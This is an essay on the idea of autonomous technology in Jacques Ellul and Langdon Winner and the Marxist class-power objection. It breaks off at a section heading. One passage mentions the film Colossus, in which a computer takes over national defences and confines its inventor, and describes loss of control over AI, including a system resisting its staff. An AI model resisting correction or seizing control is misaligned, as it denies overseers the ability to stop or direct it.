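# Autonomous technology in Ellul and Winner, the Marxist reply, and AI out of control

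## What is the dispute about technology out of control?

Autonomous technology is the idea that technology has escaped human direction and now follows its own course. Versions of it have appeared in Western writing since the early nineteenth century, among people who agreed about little else. In *Autonomous Technology*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) lists Thomas Carlyle, Ralph Waldo Emerson, Henry Adams and George Orwell among those it troubled. He also includes the physicist Werner Heisenberg, who concluded late in life that technical civilisation had spread far beyond human control. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, used the idea as an excuse, writing in his memoirs that the Nazi crimes were so extensive partly because Hitler was the first ruler who could multiply crime by technical means.

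Winner rejects Speer's excuse, but finds it interesting that readers in Europe and America accepted it so willingly. The episode also shows why it matters whether anyone controls technology. If nobody does, it is hard to hold anybody to account for the results, but if somebody does, talk of runaway machines helps that person avoid blame. Marxists have usually suspected that such talk shields someone, and they answer that what looks like the power of machines is the power of the class that owns them, or of capital.

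### Ellul, Winner and Marx

Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) grew up in a poor household in Bordeaux, studied law, and spent most of his career there teaching the history and sociology of institutions. Elwell (2026), in *Technique and Control*, describes two formative events. Ellul read Marx's *Capital* as a law student in 1930, and in 1932 he had a sudden conversion to Christianity, after which he joined the French Reformed Church. The Vichy government dismissed him from his university post in 1940. He farmed sheep and potatoes, worked with the Resistance, and in 1947 gave up political action because he had decided that it could not change society. His main book on technology, *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle*, came out in 1954. The English translation, *The Technological Society*, came out in 1964 and found a larger audience in the United States than the original had in France.

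Winner, born in 1944, earned his degrees in political science at Berkeley, whose leaders thought of the university as a vast mechanism for research, training and social service. He dates his interest in the subject to December 1964, when a speaker on the steps of Sproul Hall urged students to put their bodies on the gears of the machine and make it stop, as a message "to the people who run it, to the people who own it". He published *Autonomous Technology* in 1977 and the essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", his most cited work, in 1980. In a prize speech published as *The Democratic Shaping of Technology* (2021), Winner described his younger self as a "political radical" who had wanted Ellul's writings to have a prominent place in American debates on technology policy.

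Karl Marx (1818–1883) trained in law in Germany, turned to philosophy and then to political economy, and wrote the *Communist Manifesto* with Friedrich Engels in 1848. The most relevant of his later texts are the short preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859), which sums up his theory of history, and the first volume of *Capital* (1867), which discusses factory machinery at length. Marx was writing about steam-driven mills nearly a century before Ellul, but Winner credits him with what amounts to the first coherent theory of autonomous technology. Winner qualifies that credit because in Marx's account the machine still has a human master.

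### The terms

Ellul's term *technique* covers much more than machinery. He defined it as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency", at a given stage of development, in every field of human activity. Assembly lines, filing systems and propaganda campaigns are all technique. Technique need not involve a new machine. In one of Ellul's own examples, which Elwell retells, athletic training was once a matter of the athlete's and the coach's personal style, but in the twentieth century trainers began to programme diet, exercise and the movements of the body from the findings of physiology.

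Translators usually render *technique* as "technology", which leads English readers to think of devices. This bothers Winner less than most, because the English word has broadened in meaning. A Webster's dictionary of 1909 defined technology as "industrial science"; by 1961 the definition covered all the means a people uses to provide itself with material goods, and Winner thinks even that is too narrow for the way people now talk. He objects only to the phrase "absolute efficiency" in Ellul's definition. The *autonomy thesis* is the claim that technology in this wide sense develops according to its own requirements, whatever its owners or users want. Ellul bases it on characteristics he finds in modern technique, including *self-augmentation*, the growth of technique out of its own earlier results.

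People who complain that something is out of control assume that it ought to be in control. This assumption usually comes from the *instrumental view*, which holds that technology is a neutral tool whose effects depend only on who uses it and for what. Winner finds three beliefs in the ordinary picture of mastery: people know best what they themselves have made, they have firm control over it, and tools are neutral between good and bad uses. These beliefs make sense for a hammer. Hanks and Hanks (2015) argue in *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff* that the problem arises when we move from one person using a hammer to a society "using" its electricity grid or transport system. That way of speaking treats the society as one large person with one purpose, although nobody, from the engineers to the politicians, sees more than a fragment of the system.

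Marx's vocabulary starts from production. The *forces of production* are the tools, energy sources and labour a society produces with. The *relations of production* are the ownership and working arrangements under which it produces. In a nineteenth-century cotton mill, the forces include the looms, the steam and the weavers' labour. The relations include the mill-owner's ownership of the looms and the position of the weavers, who own little beyond their capacity to work and sell it by the week. A *class* is a group of people who share a position in those relations, and Marx counted three great classes in the society of his day, corresponding to capital, landed property and wage-labour. *Capital* is wealth that its owner puts to work by hiring others, in order to end up with more of it. The same loom is a weaver's tool in her own cottage and capital in the mill, so for Marx the word refers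 to a relation between people as much as a stock of equipment.

According to Marx, relations of production correspond to a definite stage in the development of the productive forces, and together they make up the economic structure on which law and politics rest. At a certain stage, the forces come into conflict with the existing relations, or in legal terms with property relations, and an era of social revolution begins. The definitions above are a common reconstruction. As Sayer (1987) points out in *The Violence of Abstraction*, Marx never says in the preface what the productive forces are, and he defines several of his other key terms in terms of one another. A good deal of later argument among Marxists comes from this lack of clear definitions.

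A reader of the preface could easily think Marx believed in *technological determinism*, the view that technology is the main cause of a society's form and changes. Winner splits the strong version into two hypotheses: that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition of all its social patterns, and that changes in technology are the most important single source of social change. Few thinkers hold both without reservation, because it is nearly impossible to isolate one cause among climate, religion, markets and other factors. But Marx wrote that the hand-mill gives a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill a society with industrial capitalists.

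Determinism and the autonomy thesis are different claims, though people often confuse them. Determinism is about what technology does to society, while the autonomy thesis is about what drives technology itself. A historian could consistently hold that a few railway magnates freely chose where to build the lines, for their own profit, and that the lines then determined which towns survived. This view is determinist but doesn't treat technology as autonomous, and a Marxist could accept it.

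Marxists and others accuse Ellul of *reification*, which means treating a relation between people as if it were a thing with powers of its own. Ellul invites the charge by writing that technique "pursues its own course" and "tolerates no judgment from without", as if it were a person. Winner replies that social scientists do the same with "society", "family" and "bureaucracy" and could hardly manage otherwise. This justifies using abstract nouns, but it doesn't settle the real question of whether a bureaucracy can want something that none of its members wants. Critics also have a practical worry. Seymour Melman, a critic of the Pentagon whom Winner quotes, wrote that men may be captives, "but only of other men". He feared that the picture of people in the grip of a Frankenstein weapons system would discourage anyone from identifying who was actually making the decisions.

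### Three questions and the short answers

The positions come apart on three questions. What drives technical change? Does anyone steer it? Would a change of owners alter it?

On the instrumental view, human purposes drive technical change, whoever holds the tools steers it, and better owners would get better results from the same equipment. Ellul argues that technique grows out of its own earlier results, that nobody can check or guide it, and that it matters very little who owns the factories. Winner holds that change comes from many partial decisions and from the needs of existing systems, that the people in charge spend much of their time meeting those needs, and that new rulers who keep the systems will have to meet the same needs. Marxists reply with the *class-power thesis*, which holds that the pursuit of profit drives technical change under capitalism, that the owning class shapes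 and uses technology to its own advantage, and that common ownership would let working people turn it to other ends. Some Marxists put the second claim less personally. They argue that competition forces every mill-owner to mechanise or go under, so the compulsion comes from capital as a system and individual capitalists have little choice either. This version comes rather close to Ellul's view of whether anyone steers technology, but explains it differently.

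Winner illustrates the disagreement over whether anyone steers technology with a story about Edgar Allan Poe, who went to see a famous chess-playing automaton in 1835 and correctly worked out that a man was hidden inside. Marx similarly thought that behind the factory's machinery was a master, in whose brain the machinery and his monopoly of it were "inseparably united". Writers like Ellul expect to find no one inside the machine. They accept that there is a privileged class but deny that its privilege amounts to control. In Winner's paraphrase, the elite merely has "a comfortable seat for the ride".

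The question about owners is the one history has come closest to testing, because owners have changed, in Russia after 1917 and elsewhere. In *The Technological Society*, Ellul (1964) dismissed the hope of subordinating technique to a new humanism. Whether the humanism was Communist or not, he wrote, "it hardly makes any difference". On Elwell's account, Ellul was impressed partly by how alike the Soviet and capitalist economies were in their aim of industrialising at any cost. The likeness is real, but a Marxist can say that Soviet planners had to match the capitalist states they were racing against, or that the workers never really came to own anything. Marxists also disagree about what a new owner would have to do. If capitalists merely misuse sound machinery, taking it over is enough, but if class interest has shaped the machinery's design, the new owners will have to rebuild much of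 it.

### Four things that "out of control" can mean

Much of the confusion comes from the phrase "out of control", which may mean that nobody directs technology's development. Winner's example is the oil tanker. Aristotle Onassis decided to build a fleet of supertankers, and naval architects chose the hulls. But when a badly built ship breaks up and its oil reaches the beaches, the accident follows decades of technical and social change. People made every decision involved, but nobody chose the overall change or its result, and hardly anyone on the beach remembers "having been consulted" about the change.

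A different complaint is that people have changed their ends to fit their means, which Winner calls *reverse adaptation*. Hanks and Hanks give the example of education, which once suggested wisdom but has come to mean having skills that someone can measure and sell. Reverse adaptation need not look like a loss of control. The clearest example may be a school that meets all its targets, if those targets were chosen because they were easy to count.

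Or the complaint may be that nobody understands the systems they depend on. Winner observes that most people are helpless when a complicated device breaks down, and that the specialist who repairs it is as lost as anyone else outside his own field. This shows that no individual understands the whole. It doesn't quite show that society lacks the knowledge, since experts can pool what they know. A Marxist would add that an owner who can hire the experts doesn't need to understand the machine to profit from it.

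Finally, a machine may act against its operators. Winner discusses the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, in which a computer takes over the defences of the United States and the Soviet Union and has its inventor locked up. He treats such stories as symbols, in which the life in the machine is human life that people have put there and no longer recognise. He thinks vulgar science fiction is mistaken in imagining that this life arose by itself. Ellul knew of the "thinking machines" of the 1950s and of automatic pilots that corrected their own errors. He classed them as techniques "of the second degree", devices for coping with the technical world, and did not suggest that they might turn against their operators.

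Ellul and Winner write about undirected development, ends bent to fit means, and systems that nobody understands. Present worries about AI centre on machines that disobey. Hanks and Hanks's article opens with one such worry, Bill Gates's 2015 statement that machines would at first do many jobs for us without being very intelligent, and that a few decades later their intelligence would be strong enough to be a concern. Either problem can occur without the other. A company could closely direct its AI research towards ends of its own choosing and still build a system that resists its staff, while a country can lose the ability to direct its road-building even though roads cannot disobey. The expression *loss of control over AI* covers both kinds of worry, because it refers to any state in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems, whether because of what the systems do or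 because people have gradually come to depend on them too heavily to switch them off.

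## How does technique come to follow its own logic, according to Ellul?

In *The Technological Society*, Ellul argues that people controlled technique for most of history. Tools were few and local, and work depended more on the worker's skill than on the tool. Villagers had generations to decide whether to adopt a new method, alter it or ignore it. They judged tools by looks and custom as well as by results. Ellul sees a late trace of this attitude in the cast-iron flowers that nineteenth-century manufacturers put on their sewing machines.

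By the early nineteenth century this had changed. *The Sociology of Technique*, a chapter of Elwell's book, lists the four conditions by which Ellul explains the change: centuries of accumulated know-how, a growing population, an economy stable enough to invest in and flexible enough to absorb novelty, and a society whose old bonds had loosened. Ellul gives most weight to the last. Churches, guilds and extended families, which had resisted new methods, lost much of their hold in the eighteenth century, while the enclosure of common land drove villagers into towns where no such group protected them. He adds that factory owners wanted profit, the state wanted power, and both saw technique as the way to get it. So Ellul accepts that class interest helped to start the process, but he denies that class interest still directs it.

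### Automatism: the method that selects itself

Ellul only briefly discusses the two features of modern technique that everyone recognises, its rationality and its artificiality, and bases his case on features he thinks others had missed. The first is *automatism*. He argues that once measurement has shown which available method is most efficient, there is nothing left to choose. A manager who approves that method is no more expressing a preference than someone who says that four is more than three. Similarly, he says, when surgeons become able to perform a previously impossible operation, nobody really decides whether it should exist.

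Ellul acknowledges that firms sometimes hold back inventions. A company may leave a patent unused, or keep its old machines until it has paid for them. He thinks capitalism slows technique in these ways, but expects that it will eventually fail to hold technique back.

The weak point in Ellul's argument is the word "efficient". Efficiency compares what a method yields with what it uses up, and someone has to decide which costs count. Suppose one loom makes a hundred metres of cloth with ten hours of labour and 50 kilograms of coal, and another makes the same cloth with five hours and 200 kilograms. The second saves five hours but burns an extra 150 kilograms, so it is cheaper only where an hour's labour costs more than 30 kilograms of coal. Where wages are lower than that, the "one best way" is the first loom. If the owner also has to pay for injuries or smoke, the ranking may change again.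 Measurement does identify the best method, but only after prices, laws and the owner's interests have determined what to measure.

Hanks and Hanks read Ellul more cautiously. They point to failed products such as Apple's Newton and the Betamax video recorder, and suggest that he need not claim that every technical change increases efficiency, only that efficiency has become the value people appeal to when they pursue and justify such change. This claim is easier to believe but much weaker, because people who all appeal to efficiency can still disagree about which method is most efficient.

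### Self-augmentation and its two laws

Ellul's second characteristic of technique is self-augmentation. Great inventors matter less and less, he says, because technique now advances by the "accretion of manifold minute details", as thousands of people in every trade make small improvements to their work. His evidence is that people in different countries often invent the same thing at about the same time. He also argues that technique grows because the problems it causes require more technique to solve. For example, kitchen disposal units let households flush food waste into rivers, the waste kills the fish, and somebody then has to develop better water treatment.

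Ellul states two laws. The first is that technical progress is irreversible within a given civilisation. The only exception he allows is the collapse of that civilisation, after which its successors may lose some of its methods.

Japan is a hard test of Ellul's law. As Hanks and Hanks recount, while the country was isolated its rulers successfully suppressed guns, which they thought undermined the samurai and the feudal order. When foreign powers came to look like a threat in the nineteenth century, Japan went back to making them. Hanks and Hanks take this to show that particular reversals are possible but that the general tendency is towards technical progress. The case seems to me to damage the law more than that, since a society that knew how to make guns stopped doing so without collapsing, and started again because armed rivals had arrived. The law holds only when states compete, a condition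 Ellul's wording leaves out.

Ellul's second law is that technique grows geometrically, because each new method can combine with all the existing ones. Geometric growth multiplies the number of methods by the same factor in every period, as in 10, 20, 40, 80. Combination would make the number grow faster than that. Ten methods make 45 possible pairs and twenty make 190, so doubling the methods roughly quadruples the pairs. If a fixed share of those pairs produced a new method each year, growth would outrun any geometric series and the number of methods would become infinite at a definite date. That has not happened, so most combinations must fail or go untried, and the number of people with the time and money to try them must limit the pace. This weakens Ellul's conclusion that individuals matter less and less, because whoever pays those people has some say in which combinations they try.

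### Unity, linkage and spread

Ellul next argues that all techniques form a whole, which he calls *monism*. Even techniques as different as an office routine and a petrol engine share a common form, he says, and nobody can keep the good uses of technique while refusing the bad ones. In his example, medicine lengthens lives and so causes overpopulation and hunger. He is right that most techniques have mixed effects, but that doesn't mean the mixture is fixed, since governments removed lead from petrol without banning cars.

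Ellul's most persuasive step is his account of how techniques link together, which he illustrates with the cotton trade. The flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers work faster than spinners could supply them with yarn. The spinning jenny ended the shortage but soon produced more yarn than the weavers could use, and the power loom then used up the surplus. Each machine created an imbalance that the next one corrected at a higher level of output. The same pressure reached beyond the workshop, as larger factories needed capital, transport, advertising and trained managers. Ellul argues that, in the end, only the modern state could coordinate them all.

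But a bottleneck doesn't determine how people will solve it. Some thirty years passed between the shuttle and the jenny, and in the meantime clothiers could get more yarn by giving work to more spinners. A machine was one of several solutions, and it appealed especially to people who wanted to pay fewer spinners.

*Universality* has two senses in Ellul. Technique spreads over the globe, and it also spreads into parts of life that people used to manage by habit, such as sport, child care and the treatment of the old. He thinks its global spread came mainly through war and commerce. Colonial armies showed conquered peoples what modern weapons and organisation could do, traders came for raw materials and markets, and every country then had to build the same kinds of port and airport for large ships and aircraft. He thinks older civilisations cannot absorb technique and break down on contact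 with it.

These examples leave room for a Marxist objection. If gunboats and trading companies spread technique, then some people imposed it on others for gain, and its superior efficiency only partly explains its spread. Ellul also notes that colonial peoples learned modern warfare and used it to expel the colonisers. As he would point out, they did not escape technique by doing so, but they did use it for an end that the colonisers opposed.

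### Autonomy

From these steps Ellul concludes that technique is autonomous. He thinks outside needs once shaped it, but that now "technique's own internal necessities are determinative". In his view, economics and politics can speed it up or slow it down, but moral judgement does not affect it, because a technician asks whether a method works, and a moral objection does not answer that question.

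Ellul's example is the police. A force that wants to catch every criminal needs telephone taps and files on suspects. It works better if the files cover people who are not yet suspects, and best if they cover everybody. Ellul therefore expected that the police would one day watch the whole population, in democracies as well as dictatorships. He expected this to happen without a reign of terror, through surveillance so smooth that citizens would hardly feel it and would mostly approve because it made them safer. On his view, it follows from the attempt to do police work as well as possible, even if no tyrant wants it.

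Ellul's 1954 forecast is impressive, but it is less convincing as proof that technique is autonomous, because "as well as possible" again depends on a choice about what to count. Legislatures fund surveillance, and courts sometimes forbid it. A police force that had to count lost privacy as a harm would settle on a different optimum. Ellul would reply that legislatures and courts give way over time, but that is a historical claim that has to be checked country by country.

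### One machine, followed through

Suppose that in about 1950 a stocking manufacturer in the French town of Troyes considers a knitting machine that makes twice as many pairs an hour as the old one. The engineer has timed both, and nobody at the directors' meeting argues for the old one. Ellul calls this kind of choice, settled by measured efficiency, automatism.

The new machine uses yarn faster than it is delivered and sits idle for part of the week, so the manager sets up a stock-control office and a night shift. At full speed the thread keeps breaking, until a fitter devises a better tension spring, which the machine's maker builds into the next model. One technique has led to another without anyone planning it. The operators need new skills, so the local technical college starts a course, and an aptitude test decides who gets a place.

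The machine also costs more than the firm has in the bank. The lender wants an eight-year sales forecast, which holds only if women buy more stockings, so the firm hires an advertising agency. Meanwhile, a ministry trying to plan the nation's credit and electricity also needs sales forecasts, and asks every hosiery firm for one on the same form. Scheduling, training, finance, advertising and state planning have all changed because of one purchase. When the maker sells the machine abroad, the training manual and the accounting methods go with it.

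Ellul considers a case in which a hundred knitters have lost their jobs. The capitalist says they will eventually find other work, and the socialist planner sends them to a factory in another region. Ellul calls both answers inhuman because they treat the worker as something to move about to suit the machine. The usual remedies, labour exchanges and retraining schemes, are themselves techniques.

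Ellul's account is plausible because nobody in Troyes intended the whole result and every step solved a real difficulty. But at several points somebody with authority could have acted otherwise. The directors could have kept all the knitters on shorter hours for the same pay, and the bank could have lent on easier terms. If the directors say that a rival in the next street would then have undersold them, they are explaining the pressure by competition between owners, and a Marxist will ask why Ellul attributes the pressure to technique.

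### From a technical society to a technical system

Ellul came back to the argument in 1977. In the English edition, *The Technological System* (Ellul, 1980), he says that the "technological society" he described twenty-five years earlier is now a stage in the past, and that technology "has become a system". By this he means that its parts depend on one another so closely that a change in one alters the rest. (His translator uses "technology" where the earlier book had "technique".)

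Ellul contrasts two kinds of factory, borrowing from the French writer Georges Seurat. In the old kind, groups of similar machines stood in separate workshops with stocks of material between them. If one group broke down, the others carried on, and one worker's mistake mattered little. The new kind has a single large machine for each stage and a continuous flow between stages, with no stocks to absorb a failure. Such a plant can run only if information moves through it as steadily as the material, often to a single control room. This is why Ellul calls the computer inevitable.

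He compares the arrangement to a brain, then warns that this is only a simile and that the structure is not alive. He says it still needs people who are trained, attentive, responsible, and "proof against sabotage or striking", because any stoppage would do so much damage. A trade unionist might conclude instead that workers who can stop an entire plant have more bargaining power than workers who can stop one shop, and that employers have a strong motive to choose docile ones.

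Ellul gives the computer the same role in society at large. Banks, railways, hospitals and police forces had each built up their own methods and files, and people had to pass information between them by letter or telephone. Computers let one organisation's output become the next one's input directly. Ellul now describes techniques as one connected system rather than many that happen to affect each other, and he writes that technology "maps its own route". Elwell's chapter on *The Technological System* adds a qualification from the computer's history. The American military paid for early machines to calculate the paths of shells, and later for the network from which the internet grew. Ellul acknowledges such sponsors but tends to play them down.

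Ellul's other new claim is that the technological system as a whole has no feedback. A thermostat has feedback because it measures the temperature of the room and adjusts the heating that caused it. When the technological system causes harm, no part of it corrects the process that produced the harm. People instead add another technique to deal with the symptom, as when a city builds a new road to relieve congestion and that road fills up too.

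American law is a partial exception, because it requires officials to assess the environmental effects of major federal projects before approving them. Elwell replies that such assessments are techniques too, that they miss many consequences, and that politicians and businesses do not always put the environment first. The 1987 Montreal Protocol is a harder case for Ellul, because governments corrected the problem at its source by phasing out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But this correction came from diplomacy, and it was easier because manufacturers could develop substitutes.

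Ellul's claim that technology lacks feedback is also hard to reconcile with his description of it as an "organism" tending towards self-determination. Organisms regulate themselves, and a system that cannot correct its faults does not. The later claim about feedback implies that technology grows without anyone steering it, not that it steers itself.

### Is "technique" a fiction?

Critics can object that every one of these steps reifies technique. Matlack (2014) reports in *Confronting the Technological Society* that when Ellul presented his ideas at a conference in the early 1960s, the Jesuit scholar Walter Ong agreed with much of the paper but objected to how it portrayed technology.

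Winner defends Ellul's use of abstract nouns, but he takes more seriously the complaint that Ellul makes technique behave like a person. He answers that Ellul does this on purpose, because people have put so much of their lives into methods, machines and organisations that they now think and act as these require. Technique can look human because human beings have become, in Winner's phrase, "thoroughly technomorphic". On this reading, "technique demands surveillance" is shorthand for saying that thousands of officials, trained to prefer whatever works best by the available measures, will keep asking for surveillance whoever is in charge.

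This defence is real but only partial. It replaces the creature with people and their habits, but if the mechanism is training and habit, one can ask who runs the schools, who sets the measures and who benefits, the kind of questions Melman feared such language would discourage.

David Roden's *In and Out of Control* goes further by rebuilding the theory without the suspect parts. He contrasts Ellul with Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher for whom modern technology is a way in which the world as a whole appears to us. Roden considers Ellul's theory more down to earth because it gives natural, observable conditions under which technical values displace others. He then divides the theory into an account of what technique essentially is, the pursuit of efficiency, and an account of when it becomes autonomous.

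Roden argues that the two parts conflict. Techniques can accumulate and combine only if people can copy them from one setting to another. He draws on Jacques Derrida's idea of iterability, that others can repeat a written sentence in situations its author never imagined, where it may serve a different purpose. If techniques are like that, no single purpose stays with them as they spread. The printing press, which Elwell discusses for another reason, illustrates this well. Printers in the sixteenth century used much the same equipment for church tracts, government forms, advertisements and seditious pamphlets. No user controlled the spread of the press, and it did not commit its users to one set of values.

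Roden therefore keeps only part of Ellul's theory. He accepts that technical change may well be self-augmenting and uncontrollable, much as Ellul describes, but sees no grounds for saying that it prescribes particular values. We need to believe much less to accept the revised theory, which drops the claim that alarmed Ellul most, that efficiency triumphs over every other value. It also leaves room for class power, since a process that nobody controls can still favour whoever is best placed to exploit each new step.

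### Is it fatalism?

Ellul opens the last chapter of *The Technological Society* by calling it vanity to pretend that the technical world can be checked or guided. In the foreword to the American edition, however, he denies being a fatalist. He says he is describing what will happen if people go on as they are, and he names three things that could prove him wrong. A general war might destroy technological society along with most of its members, God might intervene, or enough people might become aware of the threat to their personal and spiritual lives and resolve to upset the course of events.

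Only the third, widespread awareness, is something people can act on, and much of the book explains why it is unlikely. In his discussion of amusement, Ellul describes a man who comes home worn out by meaningless work and goes to the cinema, where he briefly lives a life he will never have. The film leaves him rested enough to go back to work but no more inclined to change it. If entertainment and propaganda are as effective as Ellul says, it is hard to see how large numbers of people would gain the awareness he hopes for.

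Matlack considers it unjust and superficial to call Ellul a doomsayer, and urges readers to consider the book alongside Ellul's other writings and religious commitments. This is fair to Ellul but helps the argument less, because readers who do not share his faith have only the sociology, which offers little hope.

Winner (2024), in *Effective Resistance to Technology*, a paper for a conference of the Jacques Ellul Society, asks whether Ellul rules out effective resistance. Winner admires Ellul and finds openings for rebellion in his work, including a call for defiance at the end of his book on revolution. But Winner finds no passage in which Ellul advises people to abandon a particular device or oppose a particular project, and no sketch of a better alternative. Where readers might expect a strategy, Ellul turns to Christian revelation, which he says can bring hope to people whom his analysis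 would otherwise paralyse. Winner contrasts this with Marx, who supplemented the theory of *Capital* with shorter works, such as the *Communist Manifesto*, in which he suggested what readers might do.

According to Winner, one advantage of the theory's abstraction is that it does not go out of date with particular machines, since it refers to few of them. But it gives no worked examples to people who want to apply it, for instance to artificial intelligence. Others who share much of Ellul's diagnosis have been more definite about how to respond. Nikoletos (2024), in *Cornelius Castoriadis and Jacques Ellul on the dilemmas of technical autonomy*, compares Ellul with the Greek-French philosopher Castoriadis, who also wrote of autonomous technology but called for democratic self-limitation, in which a society decides for itself what it will not do.

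Winner's paper also contains a story that could support either side. In the 1770s, indigenous people at San Luis Obispo, his home town in California, burned the straw roofs of the Spanish mission that had taken their land and forced them to work. The priests rebuilt with clay tiles, so the lasting technical effect of the resistance was a more fireproof mission.

Defenders of Ellul can treat modern successes in the same way. Hanks and Hanks cite the American environmental movement, which won clean air and water laws, but reply on Ellul's behalf that any single technology can be changed while the larger system sets the limits. Acid rain, for example, led to smokestack scrubbers and emissions trading, which are further techniques. The trouble is that this answer fits any victory. The thesis is testable only if its defenders accept that some outcome would count against it, such as a society giving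 up a useful technique, replacing it with nothing more powerful, and holding to that decision while its rivals went on using it.

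## Why did Ellul reject capitalism as the explanation, and was he on the left?

A Marxist reading Ellul on the cotton trade would attribute what happened mostly to competition between mill-owners. Ellul had accepted that explanation before he worked out his own. In *Perspectives on Our Age*, a book based on radio interviews from 1979, Ellul (2004) recalls that his father lost his job in the crash of 1929 and went from factory to factory asking for any work. When Ellul read *Capital* the following year, he felt he finally understood why.

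He then looked for people who took Marx as seriously as he did. The socialists he met mostly wanted political careers, and the Communists told him the Party line mattered more than Marx. He joined neither party. At the Moscow trials of the 1930s, Stalin's prosecutors accused Lenin's old comrades of plotting to bring back capitalism. Ellul had read and admired one of the accused, Nikolai Bukharin, and he broke with the Communists for good. His contempt deepened in March 1944, when he saw a Communist Resistance group kill all the members of another group for supporting General de Gaulle.

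Ellul never broke with Marx in the same way. From 1947 to 1979 he taught courses on Marxist thought at the Institute of Political Studies in Bordeaux. Two books came out of these courses, one on Marx and one on successors such as Lenin, Rosa Luxemburg and the Czech economist Ota Šik (Van Vleet 2018, *Ellul and Marx*).

Ellul owed his new explanation to his friend Bernard Charbonneau, a geography teacher, who in 1934 began to regard technique as the decisive force in modern society. Ellul came to think that Marx would have studied technique if he had been working in the twentieth century. He therefore considered his own theory fairly faithful to Marx, with technique explaining the twentieth century as capital had explained the nineteenth. This guess about Marx was convenient for Ellul, since a twentieth-century Marx might also have studied who owned the laboratories.

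Ellul thought that Marx shared two prejudices of his age: that each stage of history improves on the one before, and that work is what makes us human. Someone who believes both will tend to welcome the factory and object only to its owner. In *Ludd contre Marx 2*, the French anti-industrial group Pièces et main d'œuvre similarly complains that present-day Marxists have never properly criticised rule by technical experts because they belong to the same social group as the experts, and see runaway technology as a benefit.

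### The case against the class explanation

Early in *The Technological Society*, Ellul writes that it is useless to rail against capitalism: "Capitalism did not create our world ..." He soon broadens the explanation from the machine to technique. He argues that machines disrupted a society that was not made for them, that capitalism was one part of this disorder, and that technique then reorganised society to fit the machines. Stingl (2019), in *Jacques Ellul's Technological Society*, infers from this that capitalism itself has come under the rule of technique.

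Ellul doesn't deny that capitalism exists or that it makes people poor. He thinks Marx described the nineteenth century correctly but that the world has since changed. In *The Technological System*, he grants that society is still industrial but says industry is no longer its essence.

Ellul's most concrete argument concerns the growth of large firms. He cites figures, reported by Elwell, showing that in 1939 one-tenth of one per cent of American enterprises held 52 per cent of the country's industrial capital. He explains this concentration by the cost of equipment, whereas a Marxist would say that competition lets big capitals absorb small ones. Ellul argues that only a very large firm can afford the latest machines, replace them every few years, find a use for its by-products and buy raw materials in bulk. He adds that profitability often falls as a firm grows. If he is right, something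 other than profit must be driving firms to grow.

Recent evidence goes against that last step. Gustavo Grullon and colleagues, whom Elwell cites, found that most American industries have become more concentrated since the late 1990s, and that the most concentrated ones earn the highest margins. They attribute the higher margins to the firms' power over prices, not to greater efficiency. The study covers only the United States and a later period than Ellul's, but it suggests that firms grow because size is profitable, whether or not they make better use of the machines.

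If technique governs capitalism, effective methods should succeed even when they lose money. In 2018 the American firm Achaogen won approval for an antibiotic that works against some resistant infections, and it went bankrupt the next year because it sold too little of the drug. Ellul might answer that some governments, including Britain's, have since begun to pay the makers of such antibiotics a fixed annual fee, since he expected the state to step in where private firms could not support a technique. But governments took years to do so, and in the meantime what happened to the drug depended on profit.

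Ellul disputes the labour theory of value, which is central to Marx's economics. For Marx, the value of a thing depends on the labour that society normally needs to make it, and profit arises because workers add more value than they receive in wages. Ellul replies that in a highly technical society, scientific research applied as technique creates value. Suppose a firm finds a way to make a shirt in one hour when its rivals need two. On Marx's account, the firm sells at close to the two-hour price and keeps the difference until its rivals copy the method and the price falls. The gain is temporary, and labour still sets the level to which prices return. But if new methods arrive every year, prices never settle and the temporary gain becomes the ordinary way of making money, which fits Ellul's description rather well.

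Ownership can still matter even if Ellul is right about where value comes from, because somebody owns the patent. A reader could accept his account and still hold the class-power thesis, which concerns who collects the value and who decides what the laboratory works on.

Ellul rejects capitalism as the explanation because he thinks power has passed from owners to experts. He argues that money counts for little unless people with technical knowledge put it to work, and that multinational companies organise their capital around technical requirements, so no owner can act as a captain of industry any more. Jeff Bezos's 27 years at the head of Amazon seem to count against this. Shareholders can also dismiss engineers, who can rarely dismiss them in return.

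Ellul's argument about experts is also hard to reconcile with the autonomy thesis. He takes the idea from the Yugoslav dissident Milovan Djilas that socialist countries have a new class too, made up of the people who control administrative and scientific techniques. He calls these experts an aristocracy and a ruling class, though he adds that they nowhere hold complete political power and that "technocracy" is therefore the wrong word. But if they rule at all, he has kept the class explanation and only changed which class rules. He still has to show that the experts serve technique rather than themselves.

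### The comparison with communism

The arguments about large firms, value and experts mostly concern capitalist countries, and they would be just as strong or weak if Russia had never had a revolution. At most, they show that capitalists have lost control of capitalism. Ellul also argues that replacing the capitalists would change little, and that argument depends on his claim that capitalist and communist societies converge.

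Ellul's account of alienation also depends on this. Marx used the word for what happens to people when their work cuts them off from what they make, from nature, from others and from themselves. Marx blamed capitalism, but Ellul, as Van Vleet explains, mainly blamed technique, because people who live among techniques come to value efficiency and power above their ties to others. Marx would have had the better explanation if workers under communism had not been alienated.

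Ellul already held the convergence claim in *Presence in the Modern World*, first published in 1948. He lists the forces that decide the character of modern civilisation, including the primacy of production, the growing power of the state and the autonomous rise of technique. He thinks they matter much more than who owns the means of production. Later he said that a Soviet factory and an American factory are the same thing, just as a Soviet car and an American car are.

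The comparison is meant to show that ownership does not shape factories, since they turn out alike in two societies that differ in who owns them. But the economies around similar factories can still differ. In 1930, managers all over the capitalist world were laying off workers because customers had stopped buying, and Soviet managers were not. The slump that cost Ellul's father his job came from the way capitalist firms depend on sales and credit, and the similarity of the machines does not explain it. Ellul had found an explanation in *Capital*, but his own theory leaves it out.

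His other evidence for convergence was economic planning. According to *Technique and Control*, he argued that planning belongs to no political doctrine, since communist and capitalist governments both do it and a technical economy cannot work without it. He thought only two systems suited such an economy: full state planning, and corporatism, in which the state manages industry together with organised employers and workers. He expected liberal capitalism to give way to one or the other because he thought the most efficient system was the most probable. Since then most planned economies have collapsed or turned to markets. Elwell is right that American governments have intervened more after each crisis, but that is a much smaller change than Ellul forecast.

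The convergence claim also annoyed people on the right. A reviewer in the American libertarian magazine *Reason* wrote that the differences between "good guys and bad guys" were far from superficial and dismissed autonomous technique as fantasy.

### The revolution that computers might have allowed

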